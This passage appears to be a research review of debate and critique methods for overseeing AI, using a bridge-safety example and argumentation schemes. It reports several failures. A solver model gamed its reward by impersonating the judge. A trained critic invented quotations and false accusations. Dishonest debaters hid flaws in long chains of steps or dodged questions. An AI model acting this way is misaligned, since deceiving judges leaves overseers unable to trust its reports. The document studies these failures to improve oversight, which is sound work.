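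Elasky and colleagues cite similar results for computer code by Nat McAleese and colleagues (2024), but caution that model critics can invent problems. An invented flaw in code wastes some of a programmer's time if a quick test exposes it, but an invented conflict of interest is harder to disprove and could lead the council to ignore a reliable engineer.

Saunders and colleagues also found that models often seemed to detect flaws in a summary that their critiques didn't explain. They found no clear sign that this gap between detection and explanation was narrower in larger models. Although the experiment didn't test critical questions, they might help, because a question about backup evidence directs the model to a specific possible flaw.

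The experiments also compared critiques with other uses of the same computing power. Revising a summary in response to a good critique improved it more than revising it without one. But generating several revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. As with self-questioning, some of the benefit may come from making more attempts.

### People and models as judges

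Most of these judges were language models, and people may respond differently. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

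After debate, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, accuracy changed little after consultancy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is encouraging but less certain than it looks, because dropping their false beliefs and guessing would have brought people to 50%, more than half of the way to 57.6%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, guessing could also produce a score of 57.6%.

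Carro and colleagues found that 74% of the judgments people held with at least 75% confidence after a debate were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments in the same pool. An auditor could therefore set aside the cases where the judge remains unsure.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the models were not told to hold false beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (which could be chance), and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs, debate rarely corrected them. This is weaker evidence against debate, because a model that keeps a belief given in its prompt may simply be following instructions.

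The claim that lies are easy to refute has mixed support too. In both 2024 studies, debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. But *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that in conversations with a single model, truth and falsehood were equally persuasive to people who had little confidence in their initial answer. Falsehood was less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Someone who consults a model about a bridge is likely to be unsure of the answer.

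### When a critic trains to win

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method, and a critic may behave differently once it has been trained against the judge thousands of times. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on questions about texts hidden from the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used hard maths problems instead. They rewarded a Gemini model whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted its solution, and used the correct answers only to measure the results.

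Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Before training was a third complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or commented on the judging. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that earned rewards for getting solutions rejected, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that peak. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

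The critic also learned to argue unfairly. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Telling it to act as an "honest broker" made no lasting difference, because the rewards favoured attack. The researchers also had to keep critiques to 150 words or fewer, because without a limit the critic won nearly every time by writing at length.

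A critic that asks Walton's questions could learn the same tricks. "Did Dr Lee really inspect the bridge?" contains no false statement, but it can still raise doubt if asked in the right tone. Carneades partly addresses this by giving a charge of dishonesty no effect until somebody supports it with evidence. Khan and colleagues applied a similar rule. They used a program to mark which quotations appeared in the story, and told judges to trust only those.

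Kenton and colleagues also tried making solutions easier to check by having the solver write them in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell quickly. This result is a reason not to assume that a tidier layout makes a judge harder to fool, although numbered steps are not argumentation schemes.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes experiments by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in 2020, in which people debated simple but counterintuitive physics questions. The experiments drew attention to a problem that researchers now call obfuscated arguments, which better judges alone won't solve. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, and every step that the judge examines looks fine. The honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to say which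 step fails, and the dishonest debater may not know either.

Suppose a report argues in 100 steps that the bridge is safe, and each step has a 99% chance of being correct. If errors are independent, the chance that the whole chain is correct is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Scheme-by-scheme checking handles this badly. The checker labels each step, asks its critical questions and gets satisfactory answers. Without a specific objection, a Dung graph contains no attacks, so the procedure accepts the conclusion even though the chain probably contains an error. Asking the questions more carefully won't help if the answers are reasonable.

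In prover-estimator debate, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025, the opponent doesn't have to find the faulty step in an argument. In outline, a prover divides a claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks an estimate to dispute, and the process repeats on that smaller claim. In the bridge example, the estimator could give every step a 99% probability of being true and still deny that the report establishes its conclusion.

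The reply is theoretical, and its guarantee holds only under certain assumptions, including that small changes in the estimates don't change the final answer. A long chain of steps can easily violate that assumption. If each step in the report were 99.9% likely to be correct instead of 99%, the probability that every step is correct would rise from 37% to about 90%. Few people or models can reliably tell 99% confidence from 99.9%.

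A scheme-based checker could still use this idea by recording a probability for each answer instead of a pass or fail, and reporting the combined probability for long arguments. It could also look for rebutting evidence, such as a failed load test, which counts against the conclusion even if nobody finds the bad step.

Fixed questions do help against another tactic, evasion. Henselmans and colleagues note that the dishonest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments avoided committing themselves and steered away from the weak parts of their arguments. A debater who appeals to Dr Lee can't skip the question about who pays her if the judge insists on an answer.

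### Debate without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judge. Henselmans and colleagues argue that this limits what debate can offer on contested moral questions. Everyday policy arguments have the same difficulty. Engineers may be able to establish whether the bridge is safe, but not whether the council should pay to reopen it.

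Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, argue that debate is most valuable on questions where better reasoning could in principle defeat any position. They cite research in which majority voting accounted for most of the gains from debate on questions with known answers. Their system, CHAL, gives each model an explicit set of beliefs: a thesis, the definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims behind it, and known objections and uncertainties. The models challenge one another's beliefs, and a separate model rules on each exchange. The loser must weaken the belief in question.

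CHAL combines Toulmin's layout with the types of attack in ASPIC+. Its belief format has no place for a scheme label, so it doesn't test whether schemes improve a debate. It does show how a structured record can create odd incentives. By default, a thesis with *n* active claims has the strength:

strength = average strength of the claims × n / (n + 1)

A thesis that rests on one certain claim scores 0.5. A thesis with ten claims of strength 0.6 scores about 0.55, so a model can gain by adding mediocre arguments. Other models are supposed to weed out these arguments by challenging them, but this works only if the challenges succeed.

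In the main experiment, an "empiricist" model debated a "supernaturalist" one about whether free will exists, with ten runs for each version of the adjudicator. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored only logic, and when it weighed both logic and ethics. When it scored only ethics, under a duty-based moral theory, the supernaturalist did better with similar arguments. Giovannelli and Kent see this as a benefit, because users can inspect and change values that other systems leave hidden. For an auditor, it means that the verdict depends heavily on how the adjudicator is set to weigh logic and ethics.

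The study did not compare the structure with a simpler method, such as a single model or a vote, so it is unclear whether the structure produces better-supported beliefs. All the models, including the adjudicator, were copies of o4-mini, so they may have shared blind spots.

### Guided against free criticism

None of the experiments above compares a critic that follows a scheme's critical questions with one that objects freely, when both use the same amount of computation. The closest evidence comes from the 2025 competition on generating critical questions, where supplying schemes barely changed the number of useful questions.

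A direct comparison could use arguments with planted flaws, each matched with a sound argument that uses the same scheme. Each argument would also need a file of evidence, such as Dr Lee's contract and inspection report, so that a critic could find answers to its questions. Some flaws should fall outside Walton's lists, since a test built only from his questions would favour the critic that is given them. The same model could then play several critics.

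| Critic's instructions | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| None (the judge sees only the argument) | Whether criticism helps at all |
| Find the most serious weakness | How well free criticism works |
| Use the questions for the argument's scheme | Whether the right list helps |
| Use as many questions from an unrelated scheme | Whether any list would do |
| Use Yu and Zenker's general questions | Whether the details of each scheme matter |
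| Spend half the effort on the scheme and half on free criticism | Whether the two methods find different flaws |

Every critic should have the same total budget, including the text it uses to identify the scheme and read the list. The judge should also receive critiques of equal length, because length easily swayed the judge in the maths experiments. The researchers could run the test once with scheme labels from trained annotators and once with labels from a model, to see how much labelling errors affect the results.

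The judge should be weaker than the critic and preferably from a different model family. A smaller group of people would judge the same cases. The judge would give separate verdicts on the argument and its conclusion. The researchers would count how often each critic found the planted flaw, how often it invented one, and how often it persuaded the judge to reject a sound argument.

The test would need about 390 flawed arguments per critic to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a critic that finds 45% of the flaws and one that finds 55%. It would need somewhat fewer if both critics examined the same arguments. About 110 per critic would be enough for a gap as large as the one Saunders and colleagues found, 27% against 45%.

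A scheme-guided critic could be worth using even if it found no more real flaws than an unguided one, as long as it reported fewer false ones. Repeating the test after training the critics to win would be important, since the maths critic's worst behaviour appeared only after such training.
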